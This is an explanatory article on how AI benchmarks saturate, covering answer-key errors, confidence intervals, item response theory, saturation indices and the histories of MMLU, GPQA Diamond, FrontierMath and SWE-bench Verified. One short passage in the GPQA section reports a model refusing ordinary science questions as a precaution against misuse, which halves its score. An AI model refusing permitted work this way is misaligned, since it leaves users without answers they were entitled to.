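# Benchmark saturation: how AI tests lose their value, and how philosophical tests differ from engineering ones

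## What is a benchmark, and when is it saturated?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule and a protocol, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a new model, and customers use the scores to choose between products. Governments also rely on benchmarks. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), an assessment of 24 benchmarks, cites the European Union's AI Act and the UK AI Safety Institute's testing software as examples.

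All these uses assume that a better system will get a visibly better score. That assumption fails when a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best systems score so close together near the top of the scale that their scores no longer show which is better. A saturated benchmark can still separate a good system from a poor one.

Unlike benchmarks, conceptual tests are proposed as ways to answer a question about what a machine is or how to regard it, such as whether it thinks. The best known is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Machines now do very well on many benchmarks and on some versions of the Turing test. The consequences for a benchmark are largely statistical, but people disagree about what a conceptual test loses, if anything, when a machine passes it.

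### The parts of a benchmark

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test of general knowledge known as MMLU. One of its high-school mathematics questions asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23. The right answer is 76, because the list includes both 25 and 100. Anyone who simply subtracts 25 from 100 will pick 75.

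MMLU's tasks are 14,079 multiple-choice questions like this one, in 57 subjects including US history, computer science, law and medicine. Students collected them from free online sources, such as practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The answer key marks one letter per question as correct. The metric, or rule for turning answers into a score, is accuracy, which is the percentage of questions where the system's letter matches the key. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

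The protocol specifies how to present the questions to the model and how to read its answers. Hendrycks and colleagues began each prompt, the text they fed to the model, with a line naming the subject. They then added up to five example questions with answers, followed by the new question and the word "Answer:". They took as the model's answer whichever of the letters A to D it gave the highest probability. These details affect the score. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released that year, scored 43.9% with the examples and about 37.7% without them. Anyone comparing two developers' scores therefore has to check that both used the same protocol.

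Human reference scores help interpret these percentages, and MMLU has two very different ones. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5%. The expert score of 89.8% is an estimate, based on the 95th-percentile scores of people who took the real exams behind the questions (about 87% for medical licensing) and on educated guesses where no such figure existed. GPT-3 had already beaten the crowd workers but scored less than half the expert estimate.

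The remaining part is the harness, the software around a model during a test, which supplies its tools, memory and instructions. The harness hardly matters for a multiple-choice test, but it matters a great deal for an agent, a model that works through a long task by running programs and reacting to the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing the results of scientific papers. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where the key had 96.124991…, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made their results impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic reports the two changes together, so it is unclear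 how much each contributed to the 53-point rise.

### A test without an answer key

Conceptual tests have few of these parts. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered whether machines can think, but objected that looking for the ordinary meaning of the words would end in an opinion poll. He replaced the question with the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden man and a hidden woman and tries to work out which is which. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version most people now have in mind, the interrogator must tell a hidden machine from a hidden person.

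The game resembles a benchmark in that it produces a number, the rate of wrong identifications. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates two questions about it: whether a machine can play so well that interrogators often misidentify it, and whether we should then conclude that the machine has some degree of thought or intelligence. Repeated trials can answer only the first question, and there is no answer key for the second. Turing set aside the computers of his own day and asked only whether "imaginable computers" would do well, so he was not trying to rank machines.

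### What counts as saturation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for saturation, which they turn into a numerical index and apply to 60 benchmarks. First, the gaps between the top systems' scores must be no bigger than chance would produce in a test of that size. Second, those scores must be near the ceiling, the highest score a system can reach in practice. A saturated benchmark can no longer show a real difference between two systems at the level where the leading developers compete.

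A benchmark's ceiling is often below 100%, because some questions or answer keys are faulty. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions are faulty, after 14 experts rechecked 5,700 of them. Among the virology questions they checked, 57% were faulty. Some keys give the wrong letter. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include, and one logic question accepts a formula but rejects an equivalent one. A system that knew every subject perfectly would therefore score about 93.5%, plus any points it gained on the faulty questions by luck or by guessing what the question-writer intended.

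Other benchmarks may be worse. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field from Stanford University's HAI institute, gives a 42% rate of invalid questions for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. But the chart behind this figure is labelled "precision@50", which ordinarily means the share of true hits among the fifty items that a screening method ranks as most suspicious. If the label is right, the rate across all of GSM8K is probably much lower.

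Suppose a benchmark asks systems to give the total due on each of 1,000 scanned invoices, and mistakes in the answer key limit scores to about 96%. If the five best systems score between 94.6% and 95.5%, the benchmark is saturated, because all are near the ceiling and, with 1,000 questions, a gap of less than about two points at that level could easily be luck.

Now suppose that the five best systems score between 40% and 42%, because more than half of the invoices are handwritten and none of the systems can read handwriting. They are just as hard to tell apart, but they score far below the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues call this state stagnation. A stagnant benchmark may become useful again when a new kind of system arrives, in this case one that reads handwriting, so its owners should keep it. But they should first check the test, since faulty questions or noisy scoring can also keep every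 system at the same low score.

The two states are harder to tell apart in real data. Few benchmarks have a reliable estimate of their ceiling, so Akhtar and colleagues use the best score any system has reached instead. When the top five systems have similar scores, they are all close to the best score by definition, so the second condition adds nothing to the first. They accept that a benchmark can rate as highly saturated on their index while its scores are low, so readers still need to check the scores.

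Saturation is separate from reaching human level. If hurried clerks get 70% of the invoices right and the five best systems score 72%, 77%, 81%, 86% and 90%, every system has beaten the clerks, but the benchmark can still rank them. This is one reason Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of their definition. Another is that human scores are often missing or inconsistently measured. They also depend heavily on who takes the test, as MMLU's human scores of 34.5% and 89.8% show.

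Saturation also doesn't prove that anyone has solved the task. Suppose that all 1,000 invoices were printed, in English, and came from large American firms. Systems could tie at the ceiling and still fail on a plumber's handwritten invoice in Portuguese. The test would have weak construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Anyone who took the score as a measure of reading invoices in general would overestimate the systems. In a subtler real case, Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 could recite the rule for the order of arithmetic operations but then completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. A question about the rule alone would have overstated the model's ability to apply it.

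A high score can also come from contamination, the presence of test questions, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, and the MMLU questions came from the web. A model that has seen a question may recall the answer without being able to work it out. Gema and colleagues compared models' scores on sound and faulty questions. Knowing the subject should not lead a model to the key's answer on a faulty question, and models did generally do worse on those. In professional law and formal logic, though, some did as well or better, which Gema and colleagues take as a possible sign of memorisation. The logic result is harder to explain another way, but the law result may have a different cause. The fault they single out in law is that questions don't say which jurisdiction applies, and a model that assumes US law will often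 match the key.

Saturation is good news if the test is valid and uncontaminated. If the invoices in such a test fairly represent the ones businesses receive, and every leading system reads nearly all of them correctly, then the systems have mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues accordingly treat saturation as neutral in itself, and as a problem only where it hides remaining weaknesses. But we can't tell from the scores alone whether five systems at 95% have mastered reading invoices or have only done well on a narrow or leaked test. To find out, we would have to test them on new invoices from a different source.

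### From launch to retirement

A successful benchmark typically goes through an introduction, a climb and a period of saturation, after which its makers revise or retire it. MMLU has gone through nearly all of these stages. When it was introduced in 2020, researchers wanted a harder test because models had overtaken people on GLUE, an earlier language benchmark, within a year. The smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better on MMLU than random guessing, and Hendrycks and colleagues thought the test likely to be "an enduring and informative goalpost". It was one during the climb, when scores were spread out and a better model could show a clear gain. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that several of the strongest models have scored above 90%. That puts them only a few points below the probable ceiling.

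A benchmark can become saturated for some systems before others. *SimGuide* (2026) compared several ways of describing a user's preferences to an AI agent, running the same benchmark with three models. With Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest of them, the benchmark showed a reliable difference in all five comparisons between methods. With GPT-4o it did so in three, and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two. The benchmark was still informative for Llama but nearly saturated for Claude, so a claim that a benchmark is saturated is incomplete unless it names the systems.

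Revising a benchmark can mean writing harder questions, adding more questions or just correcting the answer key. Gema and colleagues published their rechecked questions as MMLU-Redux, and the corrections change the models' ranking because errors in the key had created some of the apparent differences between them. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B ranked eighth among ten leading models on the original questions but tied for first when only the sound questions were counted.

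Reuel and colleagues recommend that makers who retire a benchmark announce it, archive the data, point users to alternatives and mark the benchmark as retired wherever its results appear. MMLU is falling out of use with less notice. The 2026 assessment of Indian models notes that developers of leading models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score. It adds that a developer may drop a test because of its cost or for marketing reasons, so an omission does not prove saturation. These omissions leave developers of lower-ranked models without current scores from the leaders to compare with their own. Indian models, for example, have their strongest published results on MMLU and on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark that leading developers have also dropped.

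Companies have another use for a saturated test. Anthropic describes how tasks that once measured whether an agent could do something at all can "graduate" to a regression suite, which engineers run continually to make sure nothing has broken. They want a score near 100%, and a drop means something needs repair.

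## Why does a near-perfect score say so little?

### What a pass is evidence for

A test result supports a claim about a system only if the result would be less likely if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio measures this support. It is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A person's odds on the claim after the test should equal their odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

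Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that a new system can read handwritten invoices. Systems with this ability pass a certain test 98% of the time, and systems without it pass 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 98/20, or 4.9, so a pass raises the probability from 50% to 83%. But if the questions have leaked, systems without the ability may pass 90% of the time. The ratio then falls to 98/90, or about 1.09, and a pass raises the probability only to 52%.

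The company could still learn from a failure on the leaked test. Only 2% of systems with the ability fail it, compared with 10% of systems without it, so a failure lowers the probability that the system has the ability from 50% to about 17%. Engineers can therefore keep using a saturated test to catch a system that has broken.

A perfect score is weak evidence that a model is good when a worse model would be likely to get one too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how many prompts a developer needs when checking a model for harmful behaviour. A model that misbehaves on 1% of prompts and one that misbehaves on 0.5% will each often get through a short test without a fault. By the paper's formula, a clean run of 138 prompts only doubles the odds that the tested model is the better of the two, and it takes 458 to raise those odds tenfold.

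### How much of a gap is luck?

Most people who read benchmark scores want to know whether one system is better than another. A gap between two scores may just be luck, because a different set of questions might have favoured the other system. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The standard error is the typical distance between a system's score on the sample and its score on the whole pool. For questions marked right or wrong, it is

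SE = √(s(1 − s)/n),

where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions.

If the best system scores 95% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 92%, their standard errors are 1.09 and 1.36 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so it runs from 92.9% to 97.1% for the best system and from 89.3% to 94.7% for the fifth-best.

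On short tests, these intervals are too wide to settle basic questions. *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark on Australian clinical policy, tested whether leading models reach 95%. GPT-6 Astra Pro got 127 of 137 questions right, or 92.7%, with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%. That interval includes 95%, so the model may or may not meet the standard. At the same score, it would take about 350 questions to show that it falls short.

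The standard error of the difference between two scores is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is 1.74 points for the systems at 95% and 92%. By the usual convention, a gap is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 times its standard error, so this gap would have to exceed 3.4 points. It is 3 points, which could be due to chance.

This calculation uses only the two total scores, as if the systems had taken different tests. But both answered the same 400 questions, and systems tend to get the same questions wrong. An unlucky draw of hard questions therefore lowers both scores and has less effect on the gap. A paired analysis accounts for this by comparing the systems question by question. Miller's formula for the variance of the difference subtracts twice the covariance between the two systems' scores, so the standard error is smaller when the systems tend to miss the same questions.

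Suppose that both systems miss the same 16 questions, and that the best system misses 4 others while the fifth misses 16 others. The scores are still 95% and 92%, but the systems differ on 20 questions, and the best system is right on 16 of those. The standard error of the difference falls to 1.11 points, and the 3-point gap becomes significant. If the systems had no misses in common, the standard error would be 1.80 points and the gap would not be significant. The published totals are the same in both cases, so readers can't tell from the totals alone whether the best system is reliably better.

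Even with pairing, a gap can be too small to establish. If two systems are equally good, each question they disagree on is like a coin toss. The chance that the same system wins every one is about 6% with five disagreements and about 3% with six. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) points out that a significant result at the 5% level therefore needs at least six disagreements, so the smallest gap that n questions can establish is 6/n. That is 1.5 points for 400 questions and 18.2 points for AssistantBench, which has 33 tasks. The best and worst systems compared on AssistantBench were 15.2 points apart, so the benchmark couldn't separate any two of them.

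Once a system misses fewer than six questions, therefore, no later system can beat it by a statistically significant margin, even with a perfect score. *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap* (2026) gives an example from QiskitHumanEval, a set of 151 programming tasks for quantum computers. GPT-6 Astra solves 98.7% of the standard tasks, so a flawless rival attempting each task once would solve only about two more. Gemini 3.1 Pro is 1.1 points behind. One method gives an interval of 0.1 to 2.6 points for that gap, which just excludes zero, while another gives a p-value of 0.128, which isn't significant. So few tasks separate the two models that whether the gap is significant depends on the method. On a harder version with the same number of tasks, the top score is 63.8%.

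A longer test can detect smaller gaps, but the number of questions needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. Under assumptions that Miller calls reasonable, a test needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points, and about 8,700 for a gap of 1 point.

The questions also have to be independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to get several questions wrong. Miller found that accounting for this made the standard error about three times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

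### Why easy questions carry little information

So far every question has counted the same, but some separate systems much better than others. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, describes the difference. It gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, b, on the same scale. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) sets out how researchers apply it to AI, with language models as the test-takers. In the common two-parameter version, the probability of a right answer is

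P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The probability of a correct answer, plotted against ability, forms an S-shaped curve. A system whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The number a, called the question's discrimination, sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

A question's information measures how much one answer helps estimate a system's ability. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives the formula as a²P(1 − P), where P is the system's chance of answering correctly and a is how sharply the question separates stronger systems from weaker ones. With a = 1, a question that a system gets right half the time carries 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 units of information. A question it gets right 95% of the time carries 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, about a fifth as much, and at 99% the figure is 0.0099. So 400 questions that a system has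 a 95% chance of getting right provide about as much information as 76 questions that it has a 50% chance of getting right. Questions that are far too hard are just as uninformative, since one that a system gets right 5% of the time also carries 0.0475 units.

High scores have smaller standard errors, but they separate systems less well because a difference in ability hardly changes the score near the top of the curve. On 400 questions, the standard error is 2.5 points for a score of 50% and 1.09 points for a score of 95%. With a = 1, two systems that score 43% and 57% on a test of suitable difficulty would score 95% and 97% on a much easier one. The gap shrinks from 14 points to about 2, while the standard error falls by only a little over half.

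*FrontierMat* (2026) found a similar contrast in materials science. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 94.8% and 94.9% on an older test, MaScQA, but were 18.7 points apart on the newer, harder FrontierMat. Their near-tie on MaScQA didn't mean they were equally good at materials science. However, part of the FrontierMat gap may come from skills that MaScQA doesn't test, rather than from differences hidden by its score ceiling.

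In one respect, discrimination matters even more than difficulty. It is squared in the formula, so doubling it quadruples the information. Questions in real benchmarks vary widely in discrimination. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) compared models' results on single MMLU questions with their results on the rest of the test. For one question the correlation was 0.84, so getting it right was a good sign of a strong model. For others it was near zero or negative, and some models that did well overall did worse on them.

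Guessing reduces information further. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) studies exams in which candidates may pass a question with an AI's help, and its formula for how much information a question keeps also applies to lucky guesses. If someone without the skill still succeeds with probability c, a question at the test-taker's own level keeps (1 − c)/(1 + c) of its information. For a four-option question like those in MMLU, c is 0.25 and the question keeps 60%. A higher chance of passing without the skill also makes a pass weaker evidence that the test-taker has it.

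These figures depend on the statistical model used to estimate them. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that the estimated information was almost zero for a large share of questions, especially for the weakest and strongest systems. This was partly an error caused by treating each estimated difficulty as exact, and averaging over the uncertainty largely avoided that error. The two-parameter model also assumes that a single ability explains all of a system's answers. A system that is good at algebra and poor at geometry doesn't fit this assumption, so the LSIRM method adds a separate term for how well each system suits each question.

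### How wrong answer keys lower the ceiling

A wrong answer key can give a question negative discrimination, because the better a system knows the subject, the less likely it is to choose the answer marked correct. If a share e of the keys is wrong, a system that makes no mistakes will score about 1 − e. An estimated 6.49% of MMLU questions are faulty, so the ceiling is about 93.5%.

Wrong answers in a benchmark's key also hide improvement below the ceiling. If a system halves its true error rate on MMLU from 2% to 1%, its score rises from about 91.6% to 92.6%, so it seems to have eliminated only a ninth of its errors.

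Gema and colleagues estimated the 6.49% by checking 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The reviewers checked whether the question and options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the answer key marked that option. They also looked up the original source where they could. More than 9% of the sample was faulty, but the estimate for the whole test is lower because it adjusts for the sampling by subject.

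Flawed questions can keep scores far below 100%, as they did in virology. On the original questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both scored 60% and Llama 3.1 405B scored 57%, which look like mediocre results on a hard subject. When only the sound questions were counted, the same models scored 91%, 91% and 93%.

Removing faulty questions can't account for all of the score changes that Gema and colleagues report. In human sexuality, GPT-4's score fell from 91% to 43% when they left those questions out. A fall that large would require at least 84% of the questions to be faulty, even if GPT-4 had matched the answer key on every faulty one, and the worst subject, virology, had only 57%. The two scores probably come from different runs or different ways of reading the model's answers. The audit's judgments about the questions look sounder. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*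 (2025) independently rechecked 100 of the same high-school mathematics questions and disagreed with the audit about only one, where a reviewer had accidentally changed a right answer to a wrong one.

Newer, harder tests have the same problem. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently got wrong. On three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the physicists blamed the question, the answer key or the grading software in 148 of 152 cases. In one of these cases, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), while the key had √6P/18. The two are equal, but the software gave the model no credit.

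GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts, rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit. The score rose because the audit cut the number of questions from 202 to 116, while the number of right answers fell slightly, from about 96 to about 91. Removing questions is fair if they were faulty, but the reviewers checked only questions the model had failed, so any faulty question it had "passed" stayed in. CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, provides clearer evidence because the reviewers kept 49 of its 50 questions, after repairing 29 of them, and the score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. A benchmark can therefore be close to saturated even when its published scores seem to leave plenty of room for improvement.

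As systems improve, they make fewer real mistakes, but the number of wrong answers in the test's key stays the same, so a growing share of their recorded errors comes from the key. This can happen well before scores approach 100%. On ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult pictures, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that 42 to 48% of the five best models' errors were on images flagged as mislabelled.

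Small gaps between leading systems mean little when the answer keys are this unreliable. Successive versions of LayoutLM, a model that reads documents, differ by 0.19 to 0.82 points on RVL-CDIP, a set of scanned documents. But *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found several defects in the data, including wrong labels and duplicates, that each change a model's accuracy by several points. *SALUS* (2026) estimates that 37% of the examples in BIRD, a test of turning questions into database queries, contain errors. At that rate, the top system can't be reliably distinguished from the next 20. Even a few errors in the answer key can matter on a short test. If two of the 127 GPT-6 Astra Pro answers marked right on AusClinBench were wrong, the verdict would change from undecided to a failure.

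Coding benchmarks use automatic tests instead of a written answer key, and these tests also mark some answers wrongly. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, examined SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real bugs in software projects. The top ten agents scored between 76% and 80%, and no two of them differed significantly. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing fixes. Applying those tests to the top 30 agents cut the group tied for first place from 23 to five, so better checking revealed some real differences. The stricter tests also reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had different scores, but deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, which suggests that the order of neighbours on the leaderboard was mostly noise.

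### Putting a number on saturation

The saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues combines the gap at the top and its standard error in one number. It starts with the scores of the best and fifth-best systems, s₁ and s₅, and divides the gap between them by its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE.

The index is then S = exp(−R²). If the five systems have the same score, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows relative to the standard error, S falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high when S is at least 0.9, high from 0.7 to 0.9, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, low from 0.01 to 0.3, and very low below 0.01.

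They calculate the standard error in an unusual way. Instead of the number of questions, n, they use its square root, so a test of 400 questions counts as if it had 20. Their reason is that benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have tiny standard errors and rarely appear saturated. The choice makes a large difference for the test with scores of 95% and 92%:

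| | Counting √400 = 20 questions | Counting all 400 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 7.78 points | 1.74 points |
| R | 0.39 | 1.72 |
| S | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| Label | High saturation | Low saturation |

The scores are the same in both columns, but the label changes from high to low. Neither label establishes whether the systems differ. With all 400 questions counted, R is 1.72, still below the 1.96 needed for significance, so the first and fifth systems are not significantly different even though the benchmark's saturation is labeled "low". In general, R is below 1.96 whenever S is above about 0.02, which covers nearly all of the "low" range.

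The same thing happens with real benchmarks. The top five scores on MATH-500 run from 98.2% to 99.2%, and Akhtar and colleagues give it an S of 0.92, or very high saturation. Counting all 500 questions would lower S to about 0.14, although the one-point gap would still not be significant. For Humanity's Last Exam as a whole, they report an R of 1.23 and say that the exam still discriminates strongly between models. That R is a tie by their own 95% criterion, but their conclusion is probably right, because R would be about 8.7 with all 2,500 questions counted.

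When questions come in related groups, there is good reason to count them as fewer independent questions, but taking the square root of their number reduces the count much more than the evidence supports. In DROP, Miller's correction for shared passages makes 9,622 questions equivalent to roughly 1,000 independent ones, while the square root would give 98.

Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their choices mattered by changing one setting at a time across their 60 benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the benchmarks stayed in the same order.

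| Change from the default | Rank correlation with the default | Benchmarks that kept their label |
|---|---|---|
| Use the top three systems instead of five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| Ignore the number of questions | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| Count every question | 0.92 | 18.3% |

The order of the benchmarks is fairly stable, as Akhtar and colleagues stress, but only 11 of the 60 keep their label when every question counts. They note that most changes are to a neighbouring label, though MATH-500 would drop from very high to low. The index is therefore a reasonable way to compare how saturated two benchmarks are, but a poor basis for saying that a particular benchmark is saturated or for counting how many are. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) already uses the default settings without change.

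The formula also includes the number of questions, so a longer test always gets a lower S for the same scores. Any finding that longer benchmarks are less saturated is therefore partly a result of the formula.

The index also relies on total scores, because leaderboards usually publish those. It therefore can't account for whether systems fail the same questions, which decided whether a 3-point gap was significant in the 400-question example. In their paper with Hu, Dong and Zhan offer a variant that addresses this by using the differences between systems on each task, but it keeps the square-root discount.

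*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) uses a simpler rule that doesn't require standard errors. It calls a benchmark saturated if the gap between the best model and the median model is less than 5% of the possible score range. This is easy to calculate, but it treats a 3-point gap the same on 40 questions as on 40,000, and adding a few weak models could make a saturated benchmark count as unsaturated. Where results for each question are available, a paired test is a more direct way than either measure to check whether the leading systems differ.

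## How fast do benchmarks saturate, and what causes it?

Most benchmarks for language models now last only months before the best systems all score near the top, and very good benchmarks last a year or two. This rule of thumb comes from an interview with the benchmarking staff of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and it roughly fits the histories of the best-known tests.

Benchmark plateaus were common before the current generation of models. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott et al., 2022) tracked results on thousands of benchmarks. According to a summary by Akhtar and colleagues, scores on popular tests often rose quickly soon after release, then flattened as systems converged on similar solutions. Ott and colleagues did not define saturation numerically or analyse its causes, so it is unclear how many of those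 plateaus were true ceilings.

### From GLUE to FrontierMath

Researchers have tended to replace each saturated language test with a harder one. GLUE appeared in 2018, SuperGLUE in 2019 and MMLU in 2020. By January 2025 leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, and *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) gave this as the reason for creating another test. The version published a year later, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), still gives the figure as "more than 90%". Scores can't go much higher, because MMLU's ceiling is about 93.5%.

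GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions released in November 2023, lasted longer than most tests of its time. GPT-4 scored 38.8% on a subset called GPQA Diamond. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, dates its saturation to the winter of 2025, two years after its release. He attributes its longevity to an expensive development process in which several experts reviewed each question and tried one another's questions to confirm that, say, a physicist would struggle with the chemistry. In OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the top five models score between 93.7% and 96.0%. Judging by total scores alone, that 2.3-point gap would need about 700 questions to be statistically significant, more than GPQA Diamond has.

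A low score on such a test can reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability. Claude Fable 5 sometimes refuses science questions as a precaution against misuse. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 scored 93% on GPQA Diamond when an older Claude model answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 56% when refusals counted as failures.

Humanity's Last Exam was meant to be the last broad academic test with fixed answers. It had 3,000 questions at first and 2,500 in the published version. OpenAI lists Claude Fable 5.1 first with 65.0%, using tools such as web search or code, and GPT-6 Astra with 57.2%. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of models, reports a top score of 55.5% on the 2,158 questions without images. These scores make the exam look far from saturated, but Ansari and colleagues found many faulty physics questions in it, which suggests that there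 is less room for improvement than the scores imply. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* already lists the original exam as a legacy test, along with GPQA Diamond and MATH-500, and instead uses 1,000 questions selected from the exam.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of original problems by expert mathematicians, was meant to be much harder. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest ones several days. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% on Tier 4, the most difficult part, up from a previous best of 19%, according to an Epoch post relayed in Blockchain News' *GPT-5.2 Pro Achieves Breakthrough Performance in Mathematics on FrontierMath Tier 4*. A few months later, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that Fable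 5 scored 88% on Tier 4 and 87% on the easier Tiers 1 to 3. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, or 40 of the 41 private problems.

Part of this rise came from repairs to the test. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems, and the corrected version followed in June. Of the original 50 problems in Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 and removed seven. If no system could earn credit on those 19, the highest possible score on the first version was 62%, and GPT-5.2 Pro had already solved half of the sound problems. On that assumption, the best systems went from solving half of the sound problems to solving nearly all of them in less than eight months, which is still very fast. The corrections raised scores on FrontierMath as a whole but left the models' ranking much the same,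 according to Epoch posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

Tier 4 can no longer rank the leading models. GPT-6 Astra scores almost ten points higher than Claude Fable 5.1, but that is a difference of four problems. GPT-6 Astra missed just one problem, so of the problems that only one of the two models solved, it solved either four out of four or five out of six. Neither result is statistically significant.

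| Benchmark | Earlier best score | Later best score | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.9% (2020) | above 90% (by January 2025) | about four years |
| MATH-500 | 6.9% (2021) | 99.2% (2025) | about four years |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.8% (November 2023) | 96.0% (September 2026) | almost three years |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 31% (January 2026, first version) | 97.6% (September 2026, corrected version) | under eight months |
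| SWE-bench Pro | 23.3% | 80.3% | eight months |

The last row, on a test of long programming tasks, comes from OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Saturation appears to be speeding up, but the table includes only famous tests, and their starting scores differ.

Progress has also come in bursts. Burnham points to three: one around GPT-4, when models mastered simple question-answering; one with the first reasoning models, which saturated several mathematics tests; and one with the coding agents of the past year. A test that appears just before a burst can be nearly useless within months. Tom Adamczewski, also of Epoch AI, says many of the early tasks he created for MirrorCode, a programming benchmark he meant to be very hard, were saturated before its release.

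### Real gains in ability

The simplest reason a benchmark saturates is that AI systems get better at what it tests, until even its hardest questions are easy for them.

To confirm that a rise in scores reflects real ability, researchers need tasks whose answers a model can't have seen and whose grading is hard to fool. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes such a test. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 problems posed by Paul Erdős that nobody had solved as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets software check proofs, and it gets $300 of computing and 72 hours per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, while four other models, two each from OpenAI and Anthropic, solved none. GPT-6 Astra solved three more in further attempts with more money and different setups.

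No model could have memorised these solutions, so at least some of the recent improvement in mathematics is real. It is harder to say how much of the rise on Tier 4 comes from real improvement, since success on two very hard problems doesn't show how a model got the other 40 right.

### Leaked questions

Contamination can raise all the leading models' scores towards the maximum at once. If developers train them on the same public web pages, the models may memorize the same test questions, and their scores will converge even if their abilities differ.

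SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 programming tasks and keeping 500. In each task, a model must fix a problem in one of 12 public Python projects, and the original human fix is public too. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it advised other developers to do the same.

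OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required adding a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models from different companies about every task, with up to 15 turns to elicit memorized details. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their fixes. Gemini 3 Flash produced a task's description and exact fix from its identification number alone.

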